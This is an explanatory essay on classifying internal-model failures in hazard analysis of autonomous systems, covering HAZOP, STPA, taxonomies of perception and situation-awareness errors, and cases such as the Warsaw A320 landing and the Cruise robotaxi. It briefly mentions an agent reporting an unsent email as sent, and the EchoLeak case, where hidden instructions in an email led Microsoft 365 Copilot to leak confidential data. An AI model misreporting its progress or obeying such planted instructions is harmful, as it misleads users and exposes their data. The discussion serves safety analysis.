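# Classifying internal-model failures in hazard analysis of autonomous systems

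## Internal models and the hazard study

An autonomous system makes decisions without direct human control. Driverless trains have operated on closed tracks for decades, while self-driving cars, delivery robots and automatic insulin pumps operate in places where far more can happen. Each has an internal model, which is its representation of its surroundings, itself and the people and machines around it. Roboticists usually call this a world model.

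Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which engineers work out how a machine could hurt someone, ideally before they build it. Much of this work is a search for parts that might break. But an autonomous system can also cause an accident when every part works, because its internal model no longer matches the facts. Engineers therefore also have to look for internal-model failures. These occur when the model conflicts with the facts, with itself or with another party's model seriously enough to affect safety.

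### The sense, understand, decide, act loop

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe an autonomous system as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. They illustrate the first two with a barometer. A small survey drone that has to hold a fixed height above a building site can extend the example to all four.

The drone senses when its barometer measures the pressure of the surrounding air. McDermid and colleagues call a reading of this kind a sensed property. Pressure is of little use to the drone in itself. What it needs is altitude, and software has to work that out from the pressure, which makes altitude a derived property. This is the "understand" step. Near the ground, air pressure falls by about 0.12 hectopascals for every metre of climb, so a rough formula is

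altitude ≈ (p₀ − p) / 0.12

where p is the barometer reading and p₀ the pressure at ground level, both in hectopascals, and the altitude comes out in metres. With p₀ at 1013 and a reading of 1005.8, the answer is 60 metres. Real altimeters need more than this, since the calculation has to allow for air temperature and for passing areas of high and low pressure.

The pressure and the altitude form the drone's internal model, which is very small. A car's model also includes lanes, other vehicles, speed limits and the condition of the car's brakes, but it has the same two layers, readings and the conclusions drawn from them.

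The drone then decides whether to climb, descend or do neither, using a rule that compares the altitude in the model with the required 60 metres. Finally, the drone acts. The motors speed up or slow down, the drone moves, the pressure around the barometer changes, and the cycle starts again.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) concede in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* that the border between understanding and deciding is not always obvious. For a mobile robot, they count detecting an object as understanding and choosing whether to slow down or steer round it as deciding. For a medical device, classifying the patient's vital signs is understanding, and choosing whether to raise the dose is deciding. Leaving the dose unchanged is also a decision, and it can harm the patient. The border matters to analysts because they look for different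 faults on each side. They check understanding for errors in the model, and deciding for what McDermid and colleagues describe as decisions that would be undesirable even with a perfect model.

### Correct decisions from a wrong model

Suppose the drone's operator enters a ground pressure of 1013 in the morning, and by the afternoon an area of low pressure has brought the true figure down to 1010. The drone still settles where its barometer reads 1005.8, because the formula still uses 1013 and gives 60 metres for that reading. Its true altitude is (1010 − 1005.8) / 0.12, or 35 metres. If the site has a 45-metre crane, the flight plan allowed 15 metres of clearance, but the drone is flying 10 metres below the top of the crane.

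Nothing in this case has broken. The barometer is accurate, the arithmetic is right and the motors respond. The decision rule (climb if below 60 metres, descend if above) is the one an engineer would want. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) explains why the deciding part cannot correct the error. It has no other source to check the model against, so it has to treat the model as ground truth, meaning the actual state of the world. The paper gives the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. The car follows the right rule by braking hard for an obstacle, but the obstacle exists only in its internal model, and the car behind runs into it.

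A radar altimeter, fitted as a second sensor, would have caught the drone's error, and engineers do combine sensors for this reason. The understanding step compares the two instruments' readings and produces a single model. That model is better than the old one, but the deciding part must still accept it.

Confidence figures have much the same limitation. Image-recognition software may report 93% confidence that an object is a pedestrian, and a cautious rule can trigger braking at a much lower figure. But the 93% is itself an entry in the model, and the deciding part cannot check it. Molloy and McDermid warn that such figures often lack a sound statistical basis and that learned software tends to be overconfident about inputs that were rare in its training data. Extra sensors and confidence figures make a misleading model less likely, but the deciding part still gets all its information about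 the world from the model.

An autonomous system's internal model always differs from the world, so if every difference counted as a failure, the system would always be failing. The model lags because signals take time to reach a sensor, including the time a radar pulse needs to travel out and back, and software takes time to process them. If the total delay is a tenth of a second, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres before its model shows where it was. The model is also approximate because sensors have finite resolution and their precision varies with the distance to the target.

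For this reason Molloy and McDermid reserve their term "hazardous internal system state" for a model that differs "significantly" from the real world. They set no numerical threshold for "significantly", and it is hard to see how they could. An altitude error of one metre is harmless to a drone with 15 metres of clearance but may wreck the same drone as it lands. In one image they discuss, detection software missed three people at a crossing but found the pedestrian most exposed to the traffic, so the vehicle's behaviour would arguably still have been safe. Whether a difference is significant depends on how the system uses the value and on what is around the system at the time, so an analyst cannot judge it from the size of the error alone, and two competent analysts may disagree.

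### Hazards, causes and requirements

A hazard is a state or situation that can lead to harm. For the survey drone, the hazard is flying below the top of the crane on a path that meets it. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of an international standard, defines harm broadly, including damage to property and the environment as well as injury. Molloy and McDermid write more narrowly of situations that pose a risk to life. A drone crash on a deserted site is harm under the standard's definition but might not be under the narrower one, so a team has to choose between them before it starts.

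A cause is whatever brings about the hazard, here the out-of-date ground pressure. A consequence is what may follow from the hazard, such as a collision and wreckage falling on the people below. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and car makers normally also include how controllable the situation is.

Once analysts have found a cause, they write a derived safety requirement to prevent it or limit its effects. Molloy and McDermid give redundant sensing as an example of making a hazard less likely, and airbags as an example of reducing its consequences. For the drone, a preventive requirement might be "The drone shall not take off if the ground pressure is more than 30 minutes old." One that only limits the damage might specify propeller guards.

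Hawkins and colleagues place wrong beliefs among the causes in this scheme. They describe a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the relevant state of the environment and the decision the system takes, and they deliberately leave out what the system believed. In this form, the drone's scenario would be that the drone is surveying the site, a 45-metre crane stands in its path, and the drone continues at 35 metres. That is dangerous whatever the reason, and either a mistyped flight plan or an old pressure setting could produce it. The same old setting would endanger nobody over an empty field. Keeping the belief separate from the hazard lets an analyst ask which wrong beliefs could lead to a given hazard, and which hazards, if any, could result from a given wrong belief.

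### A HAZOP on a pipe

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team of engineers reviews a design piece by piece, using a set of prompts to imagine how each piece might depart from what its designers intended. The method was developed at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British manufacturer. Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, traces it to Ken Gee, a production manager who applied "critical examination", a technique ICI used on management decisions, to the design of a new phenol plant. According to *Safety first* (2016), an article from the Society of Chemical Industry, a team of three met three days a week for four months to examine the design. Kletz, the safety adviser who often gets the credit for the method, championed it later, but by his own account he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest at the time.

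Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, dates the phenol study to 1964 and the first trial of the full method to 1968. He adds that ICI had a commercial motive, because it was scaling up its plants quickly and some of them worked badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up. This helps to explain why the method's name includes "operability". Courses outside ICI began in 1974, shortly after an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough in England, and the first published guide followed in 1977.

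The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight people, led by an independent chairperson. For a new chemical plant, the team would include the engineers responsible for the process, the electrical systems and the instruments, and preferably the manager who will run the plant. The team works from a detailed drawing of the pipes and instruments and examines one line at a time.

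In BSI's introductory example, two pumps feed liquids A and B from separate tanks into a reactor, where they combine. The reactor must always contain more A than B, or it may explode.

The team chooses a part of the plant, here the line from tank A through its pump to the reactor. Someone who knows the design states the design intent, which is what the line is meant to do. This line is meant to transfer A continuously, at a greater rate than B. The team then picks a parameter, here flow, and applies a guideword, which is a prompt such as "no", "more" or "less". Combining "no" with "flow" gives "no flow of A", which is a deviation from the design intent.

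Next the team looks for causes. The tank might be empty, the pump might have stopped, or something might have blocked the line. The consequence is grave, since B keeps arriving on its own and the reactor may explode. The team looks for existing safeguards and finds none on the drawing, so it records an action: consider a low-level alarm on tank A and a flow meter on the line, each with an automatic trip that stops pump B. The trip acts on the other pump because the danger lies in B arriving without A. The record also names the person who has to follow the matter up. Then the team moves to the next guideword, and when it has used them all, to the next line. A few of the resulting entries, in simplified form, look like this:

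| Guideword | Deviation | Possible causes | Consequences | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow of A | Tank empty, pump stopped, line blocked | Explosion | Alarms for low level and low flow; trips that stop pump B |
| Less | Reduced flow of A | Partial blockage, leak, weak pump | Explosion | Same flow alarm and trip |
| More | Increased flow of A | Wrong pump or wrong impeller | Lower yield, too much A in the product | Check the pump when commissioning the plant |
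| Reverse | A flows back to its tank | Reactor pressure above pump pressure | Contaminated supply tank | Consider a non-return valve |

Too little A can destroy the reactor, while too much A only spoils the product. Like an error in a drone's altitude, a deviation is not in itself a hazard, so the team has to trace the consequences of each one to determine whether it is hazardous.

The purpose of the meeting is to find problems. The New South Wales guidelines advise the team to put off any solution that is not immediately clear, because the team cannot examine the next pipe while it is redesigning a valve. The guidelines' flow chart for the deviation "more flow" includes the question of whether the operator will know that there is more flow. If not, the team has to specify a way to reveal it. This question concerns the operator's mental model, which is their internal model of what the plant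 is doing, so the study examines the operator's beliefs as well as the pipes.

### From pipes to internal models

HAZOP was attractive for autonomous systems because it starts from a deviation. The New South Wales guidelines contrast it with failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers take each item of equipment in turn, assume that it fails and work out what happens. Applied to the drone, that method would cover the barometer, the motors and the battery, but could easily miss an accident in which all three work perfectly. A HAZOP team has to look for causes of the deviation wherever they lie, including in the weather.

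In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins names HAZOP and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) as the two hazard analysis techniques that engineers most commonly use for autonomous driving. STPA treats safety as a control problem and looks for commands that would be unsafe in a given situation.

Molloy and McDermid apply HAZOP to perception by treating information, rather than the fluid in a pipe, as the thing that flows. The part under study is the hand-over from "understand" to "decide", and the parameter is an item in the internal model. For the drone, the parameter would be altitude, and "more" would give the deviation "the altitude in the model is higher than the true altitude". The causes would include an old ground pressure, and the consequences would include a collision with the crane. The study records a derived safety requirement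 where chemical engineers would record an action.

The concept of a deviation carries over badly to learned software. A deviation is a departure from an intent, and on a chemical plant the designer can explain the intent for each pipe to the meeting. Molloy and McDermid point out that software that has learned from examples to recognise pedestrians has no such explicit specification. They propose running the study on written scenarios, which supply the missing intent. Each scenario states the type of road, the goal, the starting conditions and what counts as success, for instance that the car adjusts its speed and steering to stay in the centre of its lane. This produces a great deal of paperwork, because every guideword has to be applied to every parameter in every scenario. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge the danger of a "combinatorial explosion" and suggest modelling the system at a fairly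 high level and skipping guidewords that only repeat an earlier result.

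## How internal-model failures are classified

A team doing a hazard study can find many wrong beliefs. It needs names for them, partly to spot duplicate entries and partly because different errors need different remedies. Safety engineers, human-factors specialists and AI researchers have all published naming schemes, which mostly sort errors by different properties. Some schemes sort errors by the stage at which they entered the system. Others sort them by what is wrong with the model, or by whether the analyst compares the belief with the facts, the rest of the same model, or somebody else's model.

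### Where the error entered

Molloy and McDermid, of the University of York, sort errors by stage. Their hazardous internal system state (HISS) can concern the surroundings or the system's own condition, and they trace it back to three lists of failures:

- In sensing, the sensor does not work at all, works in a degraded way, or malfunctions.
- In perception, the software does not recognise that a sensor has failed, misses an object in the sensor's view, detects an object but rejects it for want of a classification, classifies it wrongly, or reports an object that does not exist or grossly misjudges one that does (an "illusion").
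- In understanding, the system does not recognise a perception failure, or it faces a conflict between two sensors, between its perception and a built-in rule, or between its perception and stored data such as a map.

They also describe failures of decision-making, such as when a route planner steers a car back onto a straight path after it has begun a right turn. In that case the internal model may be correct, but the planner has overridden it.

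The lists help an engineer decide where to put a check. They are less useful for counting failures, because the perception and understanding lists each include an unnoticed failure from the stage before. If mud on a camera lens hides a cyclist, the event can count as a degraded sensor, an unrecognised sensor failure and an unrecognised perception failure. Labels can also overlap within one list. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla display on which a cloud formation appears as a crossing truck. They class such false patterns as misclassification, but a nonexistent truck also fits their description of an illusion.

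Mica Endsley's scheme for human errors divides the stages differently. It is based on situation awareness, which *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) breaks down into perceiving the surroundings, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. *Endsley's taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors*, a table in a study of 200 incident reports from anaesthesia and critical care, lists ten kinds of error across these levels. At the first level, the data may be unavailable or hard to detect, or the person may fail to look at them, misperceive them or forget them. At the second, the person may have no adequate mental model, use the wrong one or rely too heavily on default values. At the third, the mental model may again be missing or incomplete, or the person may project a current trend too far into the future. In this table, a "mental model" is something people build up with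 experience, closer to an anaesthetist's general knowledge of how patients respond than to a picture of a particular patient.

Endsley's first two levels roughly match York's perception and understanding, but the York lists have no category for a wrong projection. One of Molloy and McDermid's own cases shows this gap. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software discarded the record of her movement each time it reclassified her, and at one point it predicted that she would move along the turning lanes instead of across the road. The York label for this, misclassification, describes the initial error but not the wrong projection that followed.

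Researchers have begun to apply human error types to AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks for a user. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt a method for analysing human error in nuclear power plants. They divide an agent's errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, which nearly matches the sense, understand, decide, act loop. In their example, an agent adding payments to a web application might overlook existing code (observation), fail to realise that a subscription bills the customer repeatedly (understanding), build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution). They use these categories to label visible flaws in behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

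In this example only the first two errors concern the internal model, but an analyst cannot simply discard the other two headings. The decision-making list includes misreading what the user wants and planning around a tool the agent cannot use. Both are wrong beliefs, one about the user and the other about the agent itself.

Classifying failures by stage also requires evidence that outsiders rarely have. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to extract confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a trusted user's request, which would be a wrong belief, or identified them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be a bad decision. The public record is consistent with both explanations, and investigators would need the activity logs and reasoning traces to determine which is correct.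 Even a reasoning trace does not always reflect how the software reached its output.

Two other schemes show the limits of this approach. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) adopts a division of human error into mistakes (the plan is wrong), lapses (the plan is right but is forgotten) and slips (the execution goes wrong). A robot that fumbles a cup it has located correctly has made a slip, and its internal model may be sound. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses six stages: data, state, dynamics, evaluation, action and feedback. The feedback stage is useful because what a system observes after a bad action can distort its later estimates.

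### What the analyst compares the model with

A HISS is a departure from ground truth. Leveson uses a wider test in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), which presents STPA. She calls the internal model a process model and counts it as correct only if it matches both the current state of the process and the models that other controllers are using. A controller may be a person or a machine.

Oddly, the second condition can classify an accurate model as incorrect because another controller's is wrong. One of Leveson's examples shows why she includes it. A pilot thinks the aircraft is in a mode that controls its speed, but the computer has switched to a descent mode, and the pilot takes actions unsuited to that mode. The computer's record of its own mode is accurate, so checking it against the facts would not reveal the hazard, which comes from the difference between the pilot's model and the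 computer's.

York's "understanding" list brings in comparisons inside a single system, though not always cleanly. One of its conflicts is between perception and a built-in rule, and the example is a car that perceives a bend as gentler than it is. The sideways acceleration in a bend is

a = v² / r

where v is the speed and r the radius of the curve. Suppose that the car travels at 25 metres per second and perceives a radius of 250 metres. It expects 2.5 metres per second squared, within the limit of 3 that Molloy and McDermid give for normal operation. If the true radius is 150 metres, the car will undergo about 4.2. Yet nothing inside the car conflicts at the moment it decides to hold its speed. The perceived radius satisfies the rule, and only an outside observer could see the problem. A contradiction appears inside the car once its accelerometer registers the extra force, or earlier if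 the car checks the bend against a map.

Analysts can also separate beliefs by subject. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that go wrong without any attacker, labels an error "factual" if, for example, a tool returns a hotel price of $120 and the agent reports $90. If an email fails to send and the agent reports it as sent, the label is "state", because the error concerns the agent's own progress. The HISS definition covers both kinds of error, but a team that thinks only about cameras and obstacles could easily forget errors about the agent's own progress.

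### What is wrong with the model

Leveson's diagram of control flaws labels the process model "inconsistent, incomplete, or incorrect". These categories overlap, since she describes incompleteness as the most common form of inconsistency. "Inconsistent" usually means that the model does not match the actual process; a contradiction between two beliefs inside one machine is a narrower problem. Leveson calls a model incomplete if it does not define appropriate behaviour for every state or disturbance that the process may undergo. She concedes that no model is absolutely complete, and asks only that it be complete enough to keep the system within its safety constraints. Delays can also make a model temporarily incorrect.

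Human error types are a poor guide to classifying internal-model failures. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) gives equivalents, for agents built on generative AI, of the "dirty dozen", twelve well-known causes of human error such as fatigue, stress and distraction. The equivalent of fatigue is a task that needs more context than the agent can process, and the equivalent of stress is an environment that changes faster than the agent can respond.

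Out-of-date information, however, falls under three of the twelve causes. Lack of knowledge includes out-of-date information in the model, and lack of awareness includes ignorance of events after the end of the training data. Complacency covers an agent that relies on what it learned in training when newer information is available, for instance by naming a basketball player's former team. Distinguishing between not knowing and not bothering to check makes sense for a person, and it may suggest different remedies for an agent too. But an engineer looking for all the out-of-date information would have to search under all three causes.

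*UncerTax* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) classifies uncertainty in self-adaptive robots along thirteen dimensions, including its source, its duration and whether it spreads. It helps designers anticipate problems but does not classify wrong beliefs, since a belief can be wrong without being uncertain. For example, the survey drone using the morning's ground pressure shows no uncertainty but is 25 metres out. Uncertainty does not imply error either, because a robot that gives an object only a 55% chance of being a person may be looking at a person.

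| Scheme | What the model is compared with | What can be wrong with it | Where the error enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molloy and McDermid | Ground truth; also other sensors, rules and maps within the system | Significant difference, such as an object missed, mislabelled or invented | Sensing, perception, understanding |
| Leveson | The actual process; other controllers' models | Incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent | In the original design or training, or later through feedback, updating or delay |
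| *Endsley’s taxonomy of Situation Awareness errors* | The actual situation | Data missed or misread; mental model missing, incomplete or wrong; trend carried too far | Perception, comprehension, projection |
| Ezell and colleagues | The agent's inputs and intended task | Inputs overlooked or misread; conclusions drawn from poor information or wrong assumptions | Observation and understanding, with some wrong beliefs under decision-making |
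| Bellay and colleagues | Current facts; other agents | Information outdated, missing or invented; misconceptions about other agents | No stages; twelve causes borrowed from human error |
| *HINTBench* | External facts; the agent's own task state | A false report of either | No stages |

Safety standards and guidance offer less help here. The Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, published SCSC-153B (SCSC, 2022), which sets objectives at three levels: a single computation, the architecture around it, and the whole platform. One objective is that the system tolerates operational inputs that are inconsistent with its training inputs. An analyst can derive a failure by negating this objective (the system meets something unlike its training data and carries on regardless), but has to do the same for each of the others. A later edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for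 Autonomous Systems V4* (SCSC, 2024), has the same aim.

It is unclear whether UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, or ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for AI in road vehicles, contains a list of internal-model failures. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to perception software in a partly automated car, but its aim is to ensure that the software is safe, not to classify internal-model failures. A team that must comply with either document should check it for prescribed categories before adopting any others.

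### Four categories and a rule for overlaps

For a hazard study, it is useful to begin with the comparison and then ask what is wrong. This gives four categories, which the survey drone can illustrate:

- Missing context means that the model lacks a fact, or a kind of fact, on which the safe action depends. The drone's map might have no way to represent a crane.
- A stale model holds a value that was once true and no longer is, such as the morning's ground pressure. Wrong predictions belong in the same category, because there too the model applies a value to a moment that it does not fit.
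- An inconsistency is a pair of beliefs inside one system that cannot both be true. The drone's model might hold a height of 60 metres from the barometer and 35 metres from a radar altimeter, above the same flat ground.
- A model mismatch exists when the system and an operator, or two systems, hold different beliefs about the same matter. The operator may think that the drone is waiting for permission to continue, while the drone's software has the survey down as under way.

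These definitions leave out the stage at which the error entered. A stale value can come from a slow sensor, a software queue or an operator's keyboard, so the team should record the stage separately. The York lists have good labels for these stages.

Plain misperception is hard to classify. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla that has mistaken the moon for an amber traffic light. The belief was never true, so it is not stale, and it need not contradict anything else in the car. It can count as missing context, because the model lacks the fact that no signal is there, but the fit is loose and the York label "misclassification" is more informative to an engineer.

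The categories are bound to overlap. If two beliefs cannot both be true, at least one of them is false, so every inconsistency also contains an error about the world. Most mismatches do too. A team therefore needs a rule for choosing the main category. It can start from the belief, or the gap, on which the dangerous decision depended, and stop at the first question that gets a yes:

1. Did the system hold another belief that contradicted it? If so, the event is an inconsistency.
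2. Did an operator, or another machine involved in the task, hold a different belief? If so, it is a model mismatch.
3. Was the belief once true, or was it a forecast? If so, it belongs with stale models and wrong predictions.
4. If none of these applies, it is missing context.

The checks are ordered by how much outside information they need, starting with the least. A machine can compare two of its own entries without determining which is right. With a communication link, it can compare its beliefs with an operator's. Finding a fact that is missing from the model requires someone with information the machine lacks. Any other category that fits is recorded as secondary.

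Under this rule, the same outdated pressure setting can be classified in different ways. On a drone with only a barometer, it is a stale model. If the drone also has a radar altimeter and its reading is left unreconciled in the model, it is an inconsistency. If only the site office has a radar track showing the drone at 35 metres, it is a mismatch. Each category suggests a different remedy: an expiry time for the pressure setting, a cross-check between instruments, or a message from the office. The drawback is that the category depends partly on the equipment, so category totals from two designs are not comparable.

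In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 incidents into twelve kinds of breakdown between agents and people, giving each incident every label that its source reports supported. Five of the twelve kinds alone account for 692 labels. This approach suits a study of what people experienced, and because it relies only on observable evidence, it avoids guesses about what an agent believed. On a hazard worksheet, however, using several labels without a main category could make one danger look like several.

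### Hazard or cause

The phrase "hazardous internal system state" implies that a wrong belief is itself hazardous. Hawkins and colleagues leave beliefs out of their hazardous scenarios. In a note to version 1.1 of their guidance, dated July 2026, they reject this implication and describe belief states as "merely hypothesised causes of a failure".

Their analysis of a robot with an object in its path supports them. If the robot continues at its current speed, it hits the object whether or not its model contains the object, so the same collision can occur with opposite beliefs. The word "hypothesised" is also apt, because analysts at the design stage have no machine to examine yet and are working out what it might come to believe.

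The two documents disagree less than their wording suggests. Molloy and McDermid call it "clearly hazardous" when software marks an area as drivable and there is an obstacle in it, but they assume that an earlier study has already found the hazards of the whole vehicle, and they present their own method as a search for the causes. McDermid is an author of both documents, and the 2026 date is not evidence of a change of mind. The change history puts the main revisions of version 1.1 in a later stage of the guidance, so the note may date from the first issue in 2022. A badly wrong model is the outcome to prevent for the engineers who build the perception software, but one of several causes for those responsible for the whole vehicle.

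Whether a team records a wrong belief as a hazard or as a cause still affects which dangers it may overlook. A team that lists "robot unaware of object" as a hazard may close the entry once detection improves, although a robot that detects the object and drives on will still hit it. But a team that records beliefs only as causes of hazards already on its list may drop a wrong belief that leads to an unlisted danger.

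Molloy and McDermid's worksheet offers a way out. It has columns for the function, parameter, guideword, deviation, hazard, situation, consequences, causes and derived safety requirements. The wrong belief appears as the deviation, so it is in neither the hazard column nor the cause column. The causes are the malfunctions that could produce the belief, and the team may leave the consequences blank if the deviation seems harmless. With the belief and the truth written out separately, and the hazard worded as Hawkins and colleagues recommend, part of the drone's entry would look like this:

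| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | Air pressure has fallen since the operator entered the morning's value |
| Belief | Altitude is 60 metres |
| Ground truth | Altitude is 35 metres |
| Category | Stale model |
| Hazardous scenario | The drone is surveying the site, a 45-metre crane stands in its path, and the drone continues at 35 metres |
| Consequences | Collision; wreckage falls on people below |
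| Derived safety requirement | The drone shall obtain a new ground pressure or land once the value is 30 minutes old |

Several rows may lead to the same hazardous scenario, so it helps to number each scenario and repeat the number in every row that leads to it. The expiry time in this example deals with the old pressure, but the scenario has to stay open until the team has dealt with the other rows under that number.

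## Missing context

A machine can rarely detect on its own that its model lacks a fact, so the people who design and analyse the system have to find the gap, preferably before the system reaches a situation where the fact matters.

### How a fact goes missing

In the simplest case, the sensors miss an object. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose object detector may miss translucent walls. They describe adding a different type of sensor as a remedy. A second camera would probably miss the same walls.

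In other cases the sensors pick up the object, but the system has no category for it. A car's camera may record an uncommon road sign clearly, but if the specification omitted that sign, the model cannot represent its meaning. Software can also detect something and then discard it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that was following a bus with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front half, and it ran into the back half.

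A whole variable may also be absent. Suppose that a car's model includes speed and distance but not how slippery the road is. The braking distance, leaving out reaction time, is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, μ the grip between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second, a car on dry tarmac (μ about 0.7) stops in 29 metres. On ice (μ about 0.1) it needs 204. If the designers wrote 0.7 into the software as a constant, the car will expect to stop in 29 metres on both.

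Finally, a system may leave its operational domain, the conditions in which its designers intended it to work safely, without detecting the change. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that can drive itself only on motorways. After an accident closes some lanes, the traffic moves onto a minor road. The car's model may correctly represent every vehicle and kerb nearby but omit the fact that the car is no longer on a motorway.

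### Two situations, one model

The car on ice illustrates a general argument. Let w₁ and w₂ be two states of the world, and let M(w) be the model that the system forms in state w. The decision rule D chooses an action from the model alone. Let S(w) be the set of actions that are safe in state w. Now suppose that the two states produce the same model and have no safe action in common:

M(w₁) = M(w₂) and S(w₁) ∩ S(w₂) = ∅

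Since D receives the same input in both states, it chooses the same action in both. That action cannot belong to both S(w₁) and S(w₂), so it is unsafe in at least one state. This holds for any D that works from the model, so a better planner or a faster computer will fail in the same way.

Choosing at random does not help much either. The probabilities of acting safely in w₁ and in w₂ add up to at most 1, so in at least one of these states the system will act unsafely at least half the time.

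The argument has two conditions, and each suggests a way to avoid its conclusion. First, M must contain everything the rule can use, including memory. Two identical camera images lead to different models if the car remembers in one case that it drove onto a bridge a second ago. An engineer can therefore distinguish the two situations by adding a sensor, a variable or a record of past events.

The other condition is that no action is safe in both states. A car that cannot tell ice from dry tarmac could always drive slowly enough to stop on ice, but to stop within 29 metres it would have to keep to about 27 kilometres an hour all year round. Its braking would be safe, but few people would want the car. If neither solution is acceptable, the designers can keep the system away from one of the states, for example by forbidding it to drive in freezing weather.

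Every system confuses some states. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, describes the scene that a car or a human driver perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth" (ISO, 2022). Most of the confusion is harmless. For example, a car can treat red and blue parked vans alike. An analyst has to look for pairs of states that the model merges but that need different actions.

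### The landing at Warsaw

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. It ran off the end, crashed and caught fire. Two people died and 51 suffered serious injuries.

Airliners slow down on the runway partly by reversing engine thrust. Doing this in flight could be disastrous, so the A320's software kept the thrust reversers locked until it determined that the aircraft was on the ground. According to Thomas's MIT slides, *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, each main landing-gear strut had to carry at least 6.3 tons, and the wheels had to be turning at 72 knots or more.

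Because of the crosswind, one side of the aircraft touched down first, so the struts did not both carry the required load. The wheels meanwhile slid on a film of water instead of spinning up. How the software combined the two tests makes no difference here, because just after touchdown the aircraft failed both:

| | In flight | Just after touchdown at Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6.3 tons on each main strut | No | No |
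| Wheels turning at 72 knots or more | No | No |
| Conclusion in the model | In the air | In the air |
| Safe action | Keep the reversers locked | Release the reversers |

Only the last row differs between the two columns. No rule using only these two tests could have been right in both situations. According to Thomas, the wheel brakes did not work for 4 seconds and the reversers did not deploy for 9 seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway.

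No component had failed, which helps explain why the usual checks missed the problem. Thomas lists such checks, including duplicate load and wheel-speed sensors and tests that simulate the failure of a single sensor. At Warsaw, a duplicate sensor would have given the same correct reading as the first. Duplicates protect against a broken sensor but do not help the model distinguish between two states that produce the same readings.

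In South Carolina in 2008, the tyres of a Learjet 60 disintegrated during take-off and damaged the sensors that show whether the landing gear is on the ground. As at Warsaw, the computer wrongly treated the aircraft as airborne. It did not carry out the pilots' command for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. Four people died. Better protection for the sensors might have prevented the computer's error, whereas at Warsaw the sensors were accurate and the test itself was inadequate.

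Airbus later lowered the load threshold from 6.3 tons to 2. An aircraft with 4 tons on one strut would now count as being on the ground, so the change corrects many cases in which the old threshold classified a landing as flight. But it adds no variable to the model, which still doesn't represent water on the runway. An aircraft with less than 2 tons on one strut and its wheels sliding would still fail both tests.

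The pilots knew that they had landed, but the software did not let them override it. Under the rule for overlapping categories, a worksheet would therefore list Warsaw first as a model mismatch and second as missing context. The mismatch suggests giving the pilots an override, while the missing context explains why the software was wrong and suggests a better test for being on the ground.

### The pedestrian under the Cruise robotaxi

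In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a road in San Francisco. According to Koopman and Widen, another vehicle had hit the pedestrian and thrown them into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked hard but struck them too. It stopped, lost track of the pedestrian, and then pulled over to the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian, who ended up almost entirely under its rear.

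Pulling over after a collision is often sensible because it clears the lane. It is safe if the injured person is lying well away from the car, but extremely dangerous if the person is under it. Once the model lost the pedestrian's position, it could no longer distinguish between these two cases.

Unlike at Warsaw, the car had one action that was reasonably safe in both cases, which was to stay where it was. But a rule to stop whenever anything is unclear would create dangers of its own, because some robotaxis get in the way by stopping when they cannot handle a situation. Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency responders counted at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, a figure that later rose to 74. The case for staying still is much stronger when the car has just hit someone, and Koopman and Widen reject the company's attempt to present the accident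 as an unforeseeable freak event.

A more precise remedy is to keep a record of the pedestrian in the model. The car had been tracking a pedestrian moments earlier, as the Uber car in Tempe had before its software discarded the record of Elaine Herzberg's movement. An entry reading "pedestrian struck, position unknown" would have distinguished the car's model from that of an empty road. A derived safety requirement could then rely on that entry: "After contact with a person, the vehicle shall not move until it or a remote operator has located that person."

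### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Koopman and Widen's account is short, but it states what the robotaxi lost track of. Public accounts of autonomous vehicles often leave this out, as the reports about Waymo in 2026 do.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars in San Francisco that were running a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

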